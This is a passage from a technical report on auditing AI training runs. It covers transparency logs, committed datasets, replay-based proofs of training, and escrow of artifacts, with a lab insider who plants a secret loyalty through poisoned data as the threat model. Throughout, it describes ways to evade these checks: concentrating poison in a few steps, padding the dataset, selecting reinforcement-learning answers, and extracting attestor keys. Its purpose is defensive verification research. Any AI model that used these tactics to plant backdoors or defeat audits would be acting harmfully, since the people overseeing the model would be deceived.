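The announcement also promised witnesses "soon", and Sigstore's *Releases* lists the feature in version 2.0.1, from November 2025. Log operators still have to recruit witnesses, so an auditor should check a log for countersignatures before relying on it.

*Rekor v2 Signing*, documentation for an NVIDIA software project, describes the log as a way to prevent people from hiding signatures they have produced. This works only if the people who check signatures reject any that are missing from the log. A lab can sign any number of commitments in private, so the auditor must disregard any that the lab didn't log.

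The auditor and the lab also have to agree beforehand on the log, the lab's signing identity and a unique name for each training run. The first entry under a run's name is the declaration, and any later entry is an amendment. The lab could still register ten runs with ten different datasets and later claim that its model came from any one of them. The auditor can therefore demand an account of every registered run, including the abandoned ones, but must also check which run produced the model.

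### SCITT, a general standard

Rekor was built for software, but the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has a working group on logs for signed statements about any kind of product. The group is called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). Meiklejohn and colleagues chose Sigstore over SCITT in 2025, partly because SCITT was still too early in its development for production use.

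*Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the IETF group's document list, shows that the architecture by Birkholz and colleagues became a proposed standard, RFC 9943, in June 2026. A specification of programming interfaces is with the editor who prepares standards for publication. The IETF's steering group plans to consider one receipt format on 17 December 2026, and a second receipt format is a new draft. The list also has 39 related documents, nearly all of them individual drafts with no formal standing. Many deal with records of what AI agents do, and one deals with logs that hold only hashes, but no title mentions training data.

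With SCITT, a lab can keep a declaration confidential by registering its hash instead of its text, although a short statement needs a salt to prevent guessing. Statements about the same thing share a "subject", which could be the name of the training run. The lab can register one statement with several logs, so that it doesn't depend on a single operator. Each log must also include a public entry that sets out its rules for accepting statements. A log for AI labs could reject a second initial declaration for the same run, and an auditor could replay the entries to check that the operator followed this rule.

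Birkholz and colleagues also note that a signed statement can be false, and that a signer can register some statements and withhold others. Entries may appear in a different order from that in which they were signed, unless the log's rules guarantee otherwise.

### Changes during a run

Few long training runs go exactly as planned. A data file turns out to be damaged, a machine fails and the lab restarts from last night's checkpoint, or a reward model turns out to favor long answers and has to be replaced. A declaration that allowed no changes would therefore be useless within weeks, but allowing undisclosed changes would give an insider a chance to tamper with the run.

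The lab can record changes in a chain of amendments. Each entry contains the run's name, the hash of the previous entry and a salted commitment to the details. The details include the new root, the training step at which the change takes effect, the reason and the approvers' signatures. A run might have these entries:

| Entry | Date in the log | Details, hidden until opening |
|---|---|---|
| *E*₀ | 2 March | Original declaration |
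| *E*₁ | 19 March | Replaces a damaged file of 20,000 documents from step 41,000 |
| *E*₂ | 27 March | Restarts from step 60,000 after a machine failure, discarding 3,500 steps |
| *E*₃ | 11 May | Replaces a reward model that favored long answers |

The log already orders the entries, but the chain also protects against selective registration. If the lab leaves out *E*₁, the auditor will find its hash in *E*₂ and ask for *E*₁. If the lab prepares two amendments to follow *E*₁ and logs both, the auditor will see that both contain the hash of *E*₁.

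The rules should require the lab to log each amendment before training resumes. Rekor takes a few seconds to respond, so this hardly delays a restart. Approval takes longer, and at least one approver should be someone the lab's executives can't dismiss.

An amendment can introduce poisoned documents as easily as the original dataset can, but the auditor has far fewer documents to search. Suppose an insider uses the replacement in *E*₁ to add 250 poisoned documents. Opening about 240 of the 20,000 replacements at random gives a 95% chance of drawing at least one. If the 250 were among a billion documents, the same chance would require about 12 million openings. The Merkle tree helps the auditor find the replacements, since branches without changes keep their old hashes. For this to work, the lab must reuse the salts of unchanged documents, but it should give each replacement a new salt. Otherwise,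 an auditor who has opened the old document will know the replacement's salt and can test guesses about its content.

The stated reasons are also useful evidence. For *E*₃, the auditor could have both reward models score the same answers. If the new model gives lower scores to long answers and higher scores to praise of a certain politician, the recorded reason explains only one of the two changes.

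An insider could restart a run several times, each time with the data in a different order, and keep the result he likes best. The amendment should therefore commit to the checkpoint from which training resumes and to the discarded steps. If the restart uses a new data order, the insider shouldn't be able to choose it.

### What competitors can learn from the log

Even when every entry hides its contents, rivals can see the dates. They could infer from the example that the lab began a run on 2 March, had two problems later that month and changed something in May. Birkholz and colleagues warn that such metadata could reveal the order in which an organization built, signed and uploaded its artifacts. Names may also leak. With Sigstore, the certificate in the log identifies the signer, often by email address, so rivals could learn which engineers approve changes to a reward model. The lab can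 avoid this by putting the approvers' signatures inside the hidden details and signing the entry itself with a single company identity.

To hide the timing, the lab can publish on a fixed schedule. Every day at noon it logs one entry of constant size that covers all its runs, whether or not anything has changed. Competitors then learn neither the number of runs nor the number of amendments. But a change made at 1 p.m. has no public date until noon the next day, and an insider could use those 23 hours to try several versions and discard the evidence. The lab could prevent this by sending each amendment's hash to the auditor immediately while still publishing only the daily entry.

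### Random choices that nobody controls

The auditor must draw a random sample only after the lab commits, or the lab could place poisoned conversations outside the sample. The lab must also be unable to choose between commitments after the draw. A sample of 720 conversations misses all 250 poisoned ones among 60,000 about 5% of the time. If the lab has made 20 commitments to the same data, each with the conversations in a different order, the chance that the sample misses the poison in at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The lab could then present that one as its only commitment. Random sampling therefore depends on the log to keep the lab to one version.

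Patton and Podvig, in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a 2025 report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describe a procedure for nuclear missiles that would also work for training data. A state with 300 silos promises to keep 200 of them empty and wants to prove it without revealing which ones:

1. The state lists the 200 empty silos, adds a random number to each line and publishes the hash of every line.
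2. At a time fixed in advance, a public randomness beacon publishes a new random number.
3. A published formula turns this number into two positions on the list.
4. The state reveals those two lines, and anyone can check them against the hashes.
5. Another part of the beacon's number picks one of the two silos, which the state opens to satellites the next day.

The state reveals two lines to show whether it has listed the same silo twice. A lab could cheat in a similar way by padding its dataset with harmless conversations that it never trains on. If it adds 540,000 of them to the original 60,000, the chance of finding poison in 720 openings falls from 95% to 26%.

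Beacons run by institutes in the United States, Chile and Brazil publish a 512-bit number every 30 or 60 seconds. Chile's beacon uses earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport. Patton and Podvig also suggest drand, a beacon that several parties run jointly, and the EuroMillions lottery. If an auditor chose the sample instead, others would have to trust that the auditor hadn't warned the lab. A public draw also protects the lab from an auditor who wants to pick out its most valuable data.

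The silo formula needs one change for large datasets. It takes 32 bits of the beacon's number for each position, which allows about 4.3 billion values. In a collection of 9.7 billion documents, more than half would never come up, and an insider who had read the formula would know where to put the poison. A safer formula hashes the beacon's number together with the dataset's root and a counter *j*:

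position *j* = (H(beacon ‖ root ‖ *j*) mod *N*) + 1

The log entry should name the beacon and the time of the draw, which must be later than the entry's timestamp. A later beacon number can also set the order of the training data, replacing the number the auditor would supply. It gives the run an earliest possible start date, since nobody could have known the number before the draw. Both benefits depend on checking that the run used the number.

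### How long the evidence lasts

An investigation may begin years after training, when better detectors exist or a former employee comes forward. By then, the cryptography behind the declaration may have weakened.

If somebody discovers in 2035 how to construct two datasets with the same root, a commitment reliably dated to 2026 still binds the lab, because the lab would have had to prepare both datasets before publishing the root. Finding a second dataset to match an existing root is a much harder problem. For SHA-1, an older hash function, researchers published the first two inputs with the same hash in 2017, but nobody has publicly shown how to match a given hash.

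Signatures are more fragile, because anyone who learns to forge them can sign a false entry with an old date. A sufficiently large quantum computer could break Sigstore's default signature method. An auditor can renew this evidence without seeing the lab's data. While the old signatures are still secure, the auditor collects the log entry, its inclusion proof, the timestamp and the witnesses' countersignatures, and has a new authority timestamp the bundle with a stronger method. It also helps if several parties keep copies of old checkpoints, since a forger can't alter them all.

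Replacing a weakening hash function takes more work. Someone has to compute the old and new roots from the same files while the old function is still secure, and log the two together. They need the complete dataset and the old salts, because comparing a random sample of the two trees would probably miss a swap of a few hundred documents. The lab can postpone the problem by committing with two unrelated hash functions from the start, which roughly doubles the computation. The commitment then stays binding as long as either function is secure.

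Renewing a commitment can't restore its secrecy. If the master salt leaks in 2031, the lab can't take back the hashes it revealed in earlier audits, and anyone who kept them can start testing guesses about what was hashed.

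## Checking that the committed artifacts produced the model

Suppose a lab logs the root of a clean dataset, and the next day an engineer starts the training run with a different dataset containing 250 poisoned documents. The auditor won't find the poisoned documents, however many items they open, because those documents were never in the tree.

Most tools for protecting the integrity of machine learning check the data and leave the training process alone, according to *SciCheck* (2026), a proposal for auditing training runs in science. Checking the process is possible because training is a long series of small computations that somebody else can repeat. In each step, the training program takes the current weights *W*, the optimizer state *s* (running averages that help it set the size of each correction) and a batch of data *d*, and computes new weights and a new state:

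(*W*ₜ₊₁, *s*ₜ₊₁) = *f*(*W*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *d*ₜ)

An auditor who has the three inputs and the program *f* can run the step again and compare the results. If the engineer used a different batch, the results will differ. Replaying every step takes as much computation as the original training, so in most of the schemes below the auditor replays only some of them. The auditor must also check that the last weights in the record are those of the model the lab serves to customers, because the lab could otherwise pass the audit with one model and sell another.

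### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, designed the first scheme of this kind to settle disputes over ownership. A thief who steals a model has only its final weights, while the company that trained it can also show how the weights developed. The scheme works as follows:

1. The company saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. For every step, it also records the settings, the positions of the batch's items in the dataset and a hash of the batch.
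2. It encrypts this log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it, if possible with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the company says they were random, a statistical test shows whether they fit the declared distribution. If they came from an earlier model, the company must supply a log for that model too.
4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between neighboring checkpoints and replays the largest moves in each pass through the data.
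5. A replayed segment passes if it ends within a set distance of the logged checkpoint.

If the data is private, the company publishes only the hashes and hands over a batch when the verifier asks for it. The rule about earlier models matters for post-training, which starts from a model the company has already trained on web text. Without a log of that earlier training, the verifier can't tell whether the model already had a backdoor when post-training began.

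Checkpoints require a lot of storage. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter. If the lab trains for a million steps and saves the weights every 1,000 steps, it stores 14 TB. Saving them at every step would take 14 petabytes. For an exact replay, the auditor also needs the optimizer state, which is often larger than the weights.

According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the scheme aims only to ensure that nobody can claim a model without using about as much computation as the training took. Even this has proved hard to guarantee. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that later researchers produced false logs with little computation. The tolerance in the last step is one weak point. Because a distance reduces billions of weights to a single number, several different checkpoints may all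 fall within the tolerance, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes.

This isn't enough for an auditor of a lab, because an insider who wants to plant a loyalty in the model can use the lab's computers and doesn't mind if a forgery takes more computation than honest training. Rerunning the training steps that changed the weights most makes sense against a thief who takes shortcuts, but it could miss a batch with a few poisoned conversations, which need not change the weights any more than a clean batch does.

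### Proof of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets the stricter standard that the auditor needs. It defines a proof of training data as a protocol in which the verifier, with high probability, accepts an honest report and rejects a report of any other dataset. This must hold against any attacker using a feasible amount of compute, even one who uses more than the original training did.

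They don't claim to meet this standard and instead offer a set of tests. One relies on the fact that a model briefly remembers text it has just seen. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, they define:

*M*(*d*, *W*) = average loss on held-out text − loss on *d*

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so *M* is high when the model predicts *d* unusually well. In the experiments, *M* was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on *d*, and then slowly declined. The verifier can therefore test whether a checkpoint came from the data the lab names, without retraining. With a 1% sample of the data, the new tests take 1.3% as much compute as the training run.

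A second defense keeps the lab from freely choosing the starting weights and data order. Both come from a seed that the lab computes by hashing the whole dataset together with a 32-bit number of its choice. Changing one letter in one document changes the seed and therefore the entire order. Choosing the number lets the lab run several experiments on the same data, but it also lets an insider pick among some four billion orders, unless a public beacon supplies the number.

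Choi and colleagues match these tests, along with the replay of segments, to the known kinds of forgery:

| Forgery | Check that answers it |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
| Inventing checkpoints to smooth out the jump | The invented checkpoints show no fresh memory of the data they supposedly learned from |
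| Choosing convenient starting weights | The seed determines the starting weights |
| Designing or reordering data to steer the weights | The seed determines the order, so the forger can't know which weights a batch will meet |
| Skipping some of the declared data | Too many documents in the segment show little fresh memory |
| Adding undeclared data | A replay of the segment gives different weights |

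They tried the tests on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model, which they trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000, and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. The memory effect was clearer in larger models but seemed to weaken near the end of training. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, caution that the effect may not always occur.

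Adding data is the forgery that matters most for secret loyalties, and the memory test can't detect it, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. When Choi and colleagues secretly added computer code amounting to 5% of one segment, the memory test didn't detect it, but the weights moved further than usual in that segment, and a replay confirmed the difference. The added code was about 25 million tokens, however, while 250 poisoned documents of 2,000 tokens each would total half a million. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors, or a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. To detect those, the auditor has to replay the right segment precisely enough to reveal a small change.

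### Why an honest replay can give a different result

In practice, two honest training runs on different hardware produce weights that increasingly differ, so an auditor can't verify a replay by checking for identical hashes. If a replay reproduced the weights exactly, comparing two hashes would reveal even a single altered document, and the lab could store a 32-byte hash of most checkpoints instead of the weights.

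The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In 32-bit arithmetic, 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.2, but 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.1 gives 0.20000002. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each large sum among thousands of parallel threads. Different types of GPU split the sum differently and have different memory delays, so they add the numbers in different orders. Srivastava and colleagues trained the same image classifier on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, data order and random seed. The models scored 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7%. Repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical results.

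They found a way to make the three types of GPU agree. The lab trains in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds to 32 bits after each layer of the model. The GPUs disagree only in the last digits, which the rounding usually removes. But sometimes a value lies almost halfway between the two numbers it could round to. For example, if one GPU computes 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3, and the runs diverge from there. The lab therefore logs which way it rounded these values, and the auditor rounds the same way.

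With this method, all three GPU types produced exactly the same weights for the image classifier (23 million parameters) and for a GPT-2 model (117 million). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the auditor's replay took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The rounding log for GPT-2 took up about 20 MB per step, which would come to 20 TB over a million steps even for this small model. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step, so nearly all of the log went unused, but nobody could tell in advance which entries would be needed. An insider could falsify the log, but this would only let him choose among models that were all trained on the declared data and differ in a few roundings.

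### Finding the disputed step

Exact replay lets the parties settle a dispute without asking a court or regulator to repeat the training. In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the client accepts the trained model by default and calls in an auditor only when something looks suspicious, an approach known in computer science as optimistic verification.

The lab puts the hashes of its checkpoints into a Merkle tree and commits to the root. The auditor trains the model again from the start and builds a second tree. If the roots match, the audit is over. If they differ, the two parties search for the place where the runs diverged. With eight checkpoints, the search might go like this:

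1. The hashes that cover checkpoints 1 to 4 match, so the runs diverged later.
2. The hashes that cover checkpoints 5 and 6 differ.
3. The hashes of checkpoint 5 match, so the first difference is at checkpoint 6.

A judge now needs to replay only the segment between checkpoints 5 and 6 to see who is right. Each comparison halves the range, so searching a million checkpoints takes about 20 comparisons. A lab that refuses to reveal one of its hashes in time fails the audit. The procedure also protects the lab, because an auditor can't accuse it without naming a segment that anyone with the files can check. If several auditors repeat the run, one honest auditor is enough to expose tampering.

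The auditor still has to pay for a second training run. That would be too expensive for most pretraining, but it may be reasonable for a short post-training run on 60,000 conversations.

*OVIG* reduces the computation needed by replaying only a random selection of segments, and it tolerates small differences, whereas Srivastava and colleagues eliminate them. A committee replays a segment from its committed starting point. It then computes the next correction to the weights twice, once from its own result and once from the lab's, and compares the two number by number. The designers set the tolerance at three times the differences they measured in honest replays on ten types of GPU. They tested language and image models, including a 4-billion-parameter model in which they trained only some of the parameters. None of the attacks they tested succeeded, including one that tried to change chosen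 answers while staying within the tolerance. The system added 14.3% to the computation.

False alarms remain a problem. When the designers changed the input length or the part of the model in training but kept the same tolerance, the check rejected up to 0.1% of honest segments. At that rate, an honest lab would have a 63% chance of failing at least one of 1,000 replays. An auditor should therefore treat a failed segment as a reason to replay it on other hardware.

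*OVIG* also relies on a deposit to discourage cheating, which the company that does the training loses if it fails the audit. The deposit has to be large enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Suppose a secretly loyal model is worth $1 billion to its principal and the audit has a 10% chance of catching it. At the 0.5% false alarm rate that *OVIG* assumes, its formula calls for a deposit of roughly $9.5 billion, less the fee for the work. An employee who cheats alone wouldn't be risking his own money.

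### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma move the replay to the lab's own machines and run it during training. Their system, Training Witnesses, writes a signed record of every step and repeats a random 1% of the steps. Because each repeat runs moments later on the same hardware, it can reproduce the step exactly without a rounding log. The verifier receives only the finished record, called a certificate.

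The design assumes that the person running the training is dishonest and controls the scripts, the data, the memory and the storage. It trusts one component, a small program called the attestor, which holds the signing keys. For each step, the system does the following:

1. It records fingerprints of the weights, the optimizer state and the batch before the step.
2. After the step, it records fingerprints of the new weights and the new state.
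3. The attestor hashes the record so far together with a secret and turns the result into a random number. This number decides whether to replay the step. The trainer has already committed to the result by then and can't cheat only on the steps that will escape a replay.
4. If the number calls for a replay, the system restores the earlier weights and state and runs the declared update program again. It compares the fingerprint of the weights, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
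5. If the lab saves a checkpoint, the record also includes a hash of all its weights and the values of a few random ones.

Each record contains the hash of the previous one, and the attestor replaces its signing key after every step, so nobody can later insert or rewrite a record. If an insider trains on extra documents and lets the system record them, the auditor will find batches that don't match the declared dataset. If he trains on them without recording them, replaying that step will fail.

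#### The fingerprint of the weights

Hashing billions of weights at every step with an ordinary hash would be slow. Liu and Sharma first compress each row of a weight matrix by projecting it onto a fixed set of random directions, and then hash the much shorter result. The simplest projection adds up the numbers in a row. Changing one weight changes the sum, so an insider who wants to keep the sum the same must change at least two. With *l* random directions, a change that leaves the projection intact must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in the row. Tampering therefore either changes the hash or alters more weights, which makes the random check of a single weight more likely to find an altered one.

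That chance can still be tiny. Suppose the projection keeps 20 numbers per row, and an insider edits 21 weights in a model of 2 billion so that the projection stays the same. The random check would check one of the edited weights about once in 100 million replays, and only 1% of steps are replayed. The mathematical guarantee gives almost no protection against a small direct edit of the weights. Tampering with the data is easier to catch, because with the usual optimizers a different batch also changes the optimizer state, which the replay compares in full.

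The evidence that the check catches direct edits is experimental. Liu and Sharma tried to change a 100-million-parameter model's answers to chosen texts while keeping its fingerprint and its other behavior the same. Every altered model they report failed the check. This is encouraging, but a determined insider would have more time and could try other methods.

#### Detection rates and overhead

In Liu and Sharma's tests, which replaced, added or removed training text, the system detected nearly all tampering at the levels that poisoning research has found effective. But the tests spread the tampering evenly over the run, which makes it easier to catch. If 250 poisoned documents fall in 250 different steps, replaying 1% of the steps has a 92% chance of catching at least one. If an insider puts them all in ten steps, the chance drops to 10%, and with a single step it is 1%. The insider would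 have to find out whether the poison still works when it is this concentrated.

Liu and Sharma measured the overhead on models from 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, which they split between two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The overhead is this low partly because the system copies data while the GPUs wait for each other. Checking the certificate takes one ordinary processor core and a constant amount of memory. The overhead rose steadily with model size in these tests, but nobody has published results for a model as large as those leading labs train.

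Real training runs are also interrupted more often than test runs. The security proof allows one attempt per run and counts an aborted run as a failure, because an insider could otherwise keep restarting until the replays missed every tampered step. A lab whose machines fail every few weeks would presumably need a new certificate after each restart, with the logged amendments linking the certificates.

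#### What the certificate depends on

The attestor is software that runs on the suspected trainer's computer. Deliberately obscure code hides its keys, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't forge its behavior, copy the code out or modify it. They say they have not had a full professional security audit. Instead, they gave the software to Kimi K3, an AI model, and asked it to produce a false certificate, which it had not succeeded in doing after eight hours. The attestor also shares a Python environment with the trainer's code, and they describe their protection of that environment as best-effort.

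That may be enough for a public leaderboard of research models, the first use Liu and Sharma have in mind. But a lab under suspicion could have a team of engineers spend months trying to extract a key from the attestor, and with one key it could sign any record it liked. Liu and Sharma chose the software version for speed, although their security proofs assume a stronger link, in which the attestor proves cryptographically that it ran correctly.

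How much a certificate establishes also depends on what the verifier has:

- With the training data and the weights, the verifier can confirm that the model learned from the declared data, and check whether a given text was or wasn't part of it.
- With the weights alone, the verifier can confirm only that a given text, such as a test question, was not in the training data.
- With access only through an API, the verifier can confirm neither.

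When a declaration is confidential, the public will usually have access only to the API. An auditor who receives the data and weights in confidence can make the full check, and everyone else has to trust the auditor's result.

### How many steps to replay

The formula for sampling documents also applies to training steps. If an insider has altered 10 steps in a million, the auditor needs about 300,000 random replays for a 95% chance of replaying at least one of them, or about 259,000 if no step is replayed twice. Either way, the audit takes more than a quarter of the compute used for the original training.

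Replaying whole segments doesn't help. If the run consists of 1,000 segments of 1,000 steps and the altered steps lie in ten different segments, the auditor still has to replay about 260 segments. If they all lie in one segment, the auditor has to replay 950.

The share of a run that the auditor must replay depends almost entirely on the number of altered steps and hardly at all on the run's length. Post-training is therefore easier to check, because its runs are usually shorter. A quarter of a 2,000-step run is only 500 steps, and an auditor with enough hardware might as well replay the whole run. For pretraining, the auditor can at least replay a random sample plus the segments where the weights moved unusually far, as Choi and colleagues do.

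The auditor also needs suitable hardware. If the lab trains on thousands of specialized chips, an outsider may be unable to repeat even one segment. Choi and colleagues suggest that the lab could retrain a chosen segment itself and save checkpoints at shorter intervals. The auditor would then pick one of the shorter segments, and they would repeat the process until the remaining segment was small enough for the auditor to replay.

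### Reinforcement learning

Replay is harder in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training data during the run. Choi and colleagues exclude this kind of training from their protocol because the lab can't derive a seed from data that hasn't been generated yet.

Small numerical differences also matter more here. A language model chooses each token at random, weighted by probability. Suppose it picks "yes" if a random number is below the probability of "yes", and the number is 0.4999999. If one GPU computes that probability as 0.5000000 and another as 0.4999998, the model will write "yes" on the first and something else on the second. The rest of the answer will then differ too, and so will its score. When the model uses tools such as web search, a replay may differ from the original run even on identical hardware, because the search results can change in the meantime.

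An auditor can avoid part of the problem by treating the logged answers and scores as ordinary data. The update to the weights is then as repeatable as any other step, and the auditor can check a sample of the scores by rerunning the declared grader. But these checks don't show whether the model wrote the answers in the way the lab declared. An insider could have the model answer each political question 20 times and log only the four answers that flatter a certain politician. All four would be genuine answers with correct scores, and the update would pass a replay.

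Replay can rule this out only if the declared seed determines every random draw and the auditor can reproduce the generation exactly. A statistical check is less demanding. The auditor loads the logged checkpoint, has it answer the same questions many times, and compares the new answers with the logged ones. If 20% of the new answers flatter the politician and 60% of the logged ones do, somebody has probably selected for flattering answers. The check needs enough answers to rule out chance, and it would miss selection that shifts the share by only a percentage point or two.

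### Who has to see the secrets

Replaying a step requires its data, the weights and the program, which are the very things the lab wants to keep secret. The schemes differ in who receives them:

| Scheme | Who replays | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | The verifier | The saved checkpoints, the settings and the data for the replayed segments |
| Choi and colleagues | The verifier | All the data, code and checkpoints |
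| Srivastava and colleagues | The auditor, and a judge for one segment | The data, settings, weights and rounding logs |
| *OVIG* | A committee with an honest majority | The checkpoints for the replayed segments, and a dataset that is public anyway |
| Liu and Sharma | Software on the lab's machines | The software handles everything, and the verifier gets the certificate, the starting state and the final weights |

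*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, expects labs to refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings, and concludes that a verifier must work without direct access to the data. However, in a run that uses each document once, an auditor who replays enough steps to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten altered steps would see about a quarter of the training data.

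Choi and colleagues propose that the verifier hold only hashes of the data and weights. The lab would load the files onto an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust, and the replay would run there. If the cluster belongs to the lab, the auditor needs a reason to trust its output. One possible solution is to use hardware enclaves that attest to the training program. Another is to record the cluster's network traffic and prove in zero knowledge that it fits the declaration.

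## Depositing the artifacts with an auditor or escrow agent

An auditor can replay a training step only if its inputs still exist. Suppose a former employee says in 2028 that somebody poisoned the post-training data of a 2026 model. The auditor finds the root in the transparency log and asks the lab for the files. The lab replies that it cleared the storage last year, or that nobody can find the master salt. The auditor can't investigate the claim with the root alone.

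With a deposit, the lab puts the artifacts and the master salt where it can't lose, destroy or withhold them on its own authority.

Evidence can also disappear while a dispute is under way. Several news publishers are suing OpenAI over its use of their articles, and the court ordered the company to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. In a motion for sanctions, the publishers allege that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI disputes the motion, and says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that it fought a demand to keep all chats because it wanted to protect its users' privacy. Even if OpenAI had good reasons, the sample depended on files that only OpenAI controlled. An auditor who draws random items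 from a declaration should therefore accept no replacements and count a missing item as a failure.

### Four forms of deposit

#### A readable copy with the auditor

1. On the day it logs the declaration, the lab gives the auditor the files and the master salt.
2. The auditor recomputes the Merkle root and compares it with the log.
3. The auditor keeps the files on computers without a network connection.

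An auditor who holds the data can search it at any time, repeat the search with each new detector, and look for altered copies of known poison, which hashes miss. Nobody at the lab learns what the auditor is looking for. Choi and colleagues assume a similar arrangement, in which the lab trusts the verifier to keep its secrets, and leave confidentiality to future work. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues point out in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) that the two sides struggle to agree on a third party and that the cost often makes such audits impractical.

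#### An encrypted copy with the key elsewhere

1. The lab derives a separate key for each item from one opening key, *K*, and encrypts each item together with its salt.
2. It sends the encrypted items to a custodian and *K* to a different organization.
3. The custodian computes a Merkle root of the encrypted items, and the lab logs it next to the root of the declaration. If a file later turns out to be damaged, this second root shows whether it changed in the custodian's hands.
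4. When an agreed event occurs, the key holder releases *K*. The auditor decrypts the items and checks them against the declaration.

Neither organization can read anything alone, and several holders can share *K* so that no single holder can release or lose it. But encryption protects the files only in storage. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that supplies training data, notes that verifiers would have to decrypt a developer's checkpoints to check them. It suggests that the trust do this in secret or hire verifiers legally bound to secrecy.

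#### A sealed copy at the lab

1. The lab copies the files to a set of drives, and the auditor recomputes the root from the drives on a computer that the auditor brought.
2. They lock the drives in a safe with two locks, and each keeps one key. The auditor adds a numbered seal that nobody can remove without visible damage.
3. The auditor comes back at unannounced times to inspect the seal.
4. To open the deposit, both sides unlock the safe, connect the drives to a computer without a network connection and recompute the root.

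Nuclear inspectors use seals in much the same way, to learn whether anyone has opened a container between visits. A chief executive could still have the safe drilled open or bar the auditor from the building, but the lab would then have to explain the broken seal or the denied access.

#### An inspection room

1. The lab loads the artifacts onto a computer in a guarded room.
2. The auditor recomputes the root to confirm that these are the committed files.
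3. The auditor reads and searches the files, and leaves with notes but no copies.

An inspection room gives access to the artifacts but does little to preserve evidence, because the lab still holds the only copy. An auditor could combine the room with a sealed or encrypted copy.

| Form | Can the lab destroy the evidence? | Can the lab withhold it? | Who outside the lab can read it before a trigger? |
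|---|---|---|---|
| Readable copy | No | No | The auditor |
| Encrypted copy | No | Only with help from the custodian or key holder | Nobody |
| Sealed copy | Yes, but the auditor will notice | Yes, but only openly | Nobody |
| Inspection room | Yes, perhaps unnoticed until the next visit | Yes, also by delay | The auditor, during visits |

### The inspection of OpenAI's training data

In 2024, OpenAI had to let authors suing it in California inspect its training data in a secure room. Futurism described this as the first time OpenAI had let outsiders view the data. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reported that the inspection computer would be isolated from the internet and all other networks.

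The New York Times, which sued in December 2023, first asked for documents about the training data in February 2024. It took until October for the two sides to agree on terms and for a judge to approve them. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024) sets out how the inspection works:

- Place and time: OpenAI provides a secure room at its San Francisco offices or another location of its choice, on business days from 8:30 to 5:00. With notice, it also tries to keep the data available around the clock so that long searches can run.
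- Equipment: the inspectors use a laptop that connects only to the computer holding the data. They can ask for extra software seven days ahead, and OpenAI may not unreasonably refuse it.
- People: every inspector signs a nondisclosure agreement, shows photo identification and signs a log on entering and leaving. OpenAI receives the names five business days in advance.
- Notes: inspectors may record file names, numbers of hits and match scores, but may not copy any training data. They bring no phones, cameras or drives. At the end of the day, they can copy their notes to a drive under supervision.
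- Excerpts: inspectors save the passages they need for court filings in a special folder. OpenAI has seven business days to produce them or object, and a judge settles any dispute that the two sides can't.
- Monitoring: OpenAI may watch from outside the room, but only to prevent copying. It must also provide a separate, unmonitored room with internet access.

In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) approved nearly identical terms for post-training data held by Microsoft. The procedure therefore already covers the kind of data that insiders have the best opportunities to tamper with.

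The inspection went badly. The News Plaintiffs told the court that they had met nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, that OpenAI had refused to install some of their software, and that it had shut down searches in progress. On 14 November 2024, their programs and search results disappeared from one of the machines. In a letter to the judge quoted by MediaPost, they said that OpenAI's engineers had erased the files and recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure or file names. They added that they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional. According to OpenAI, a change the Times had requested to the machine's setup wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, which the Times shouldn't have been using to store its searches. OpenAI says that no data was lost and that the Times only needed to run the searches again.

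A larger dispute is over whether OpenAI could have searched its training data itself. In September 2024 OpenAI told the court that it had no tools for searching the data efficiently, which is partly why the publishers had to send experts to San Francisco. The publishers now allege that OpenAI had already searched for their content several times. The public version of their motion redacts most of the testimony behind this claim. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), OpenAI says the publishers are trying to "rewrite history". Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) reports that the company considers the conduct in question routine for a heavily litigated case.

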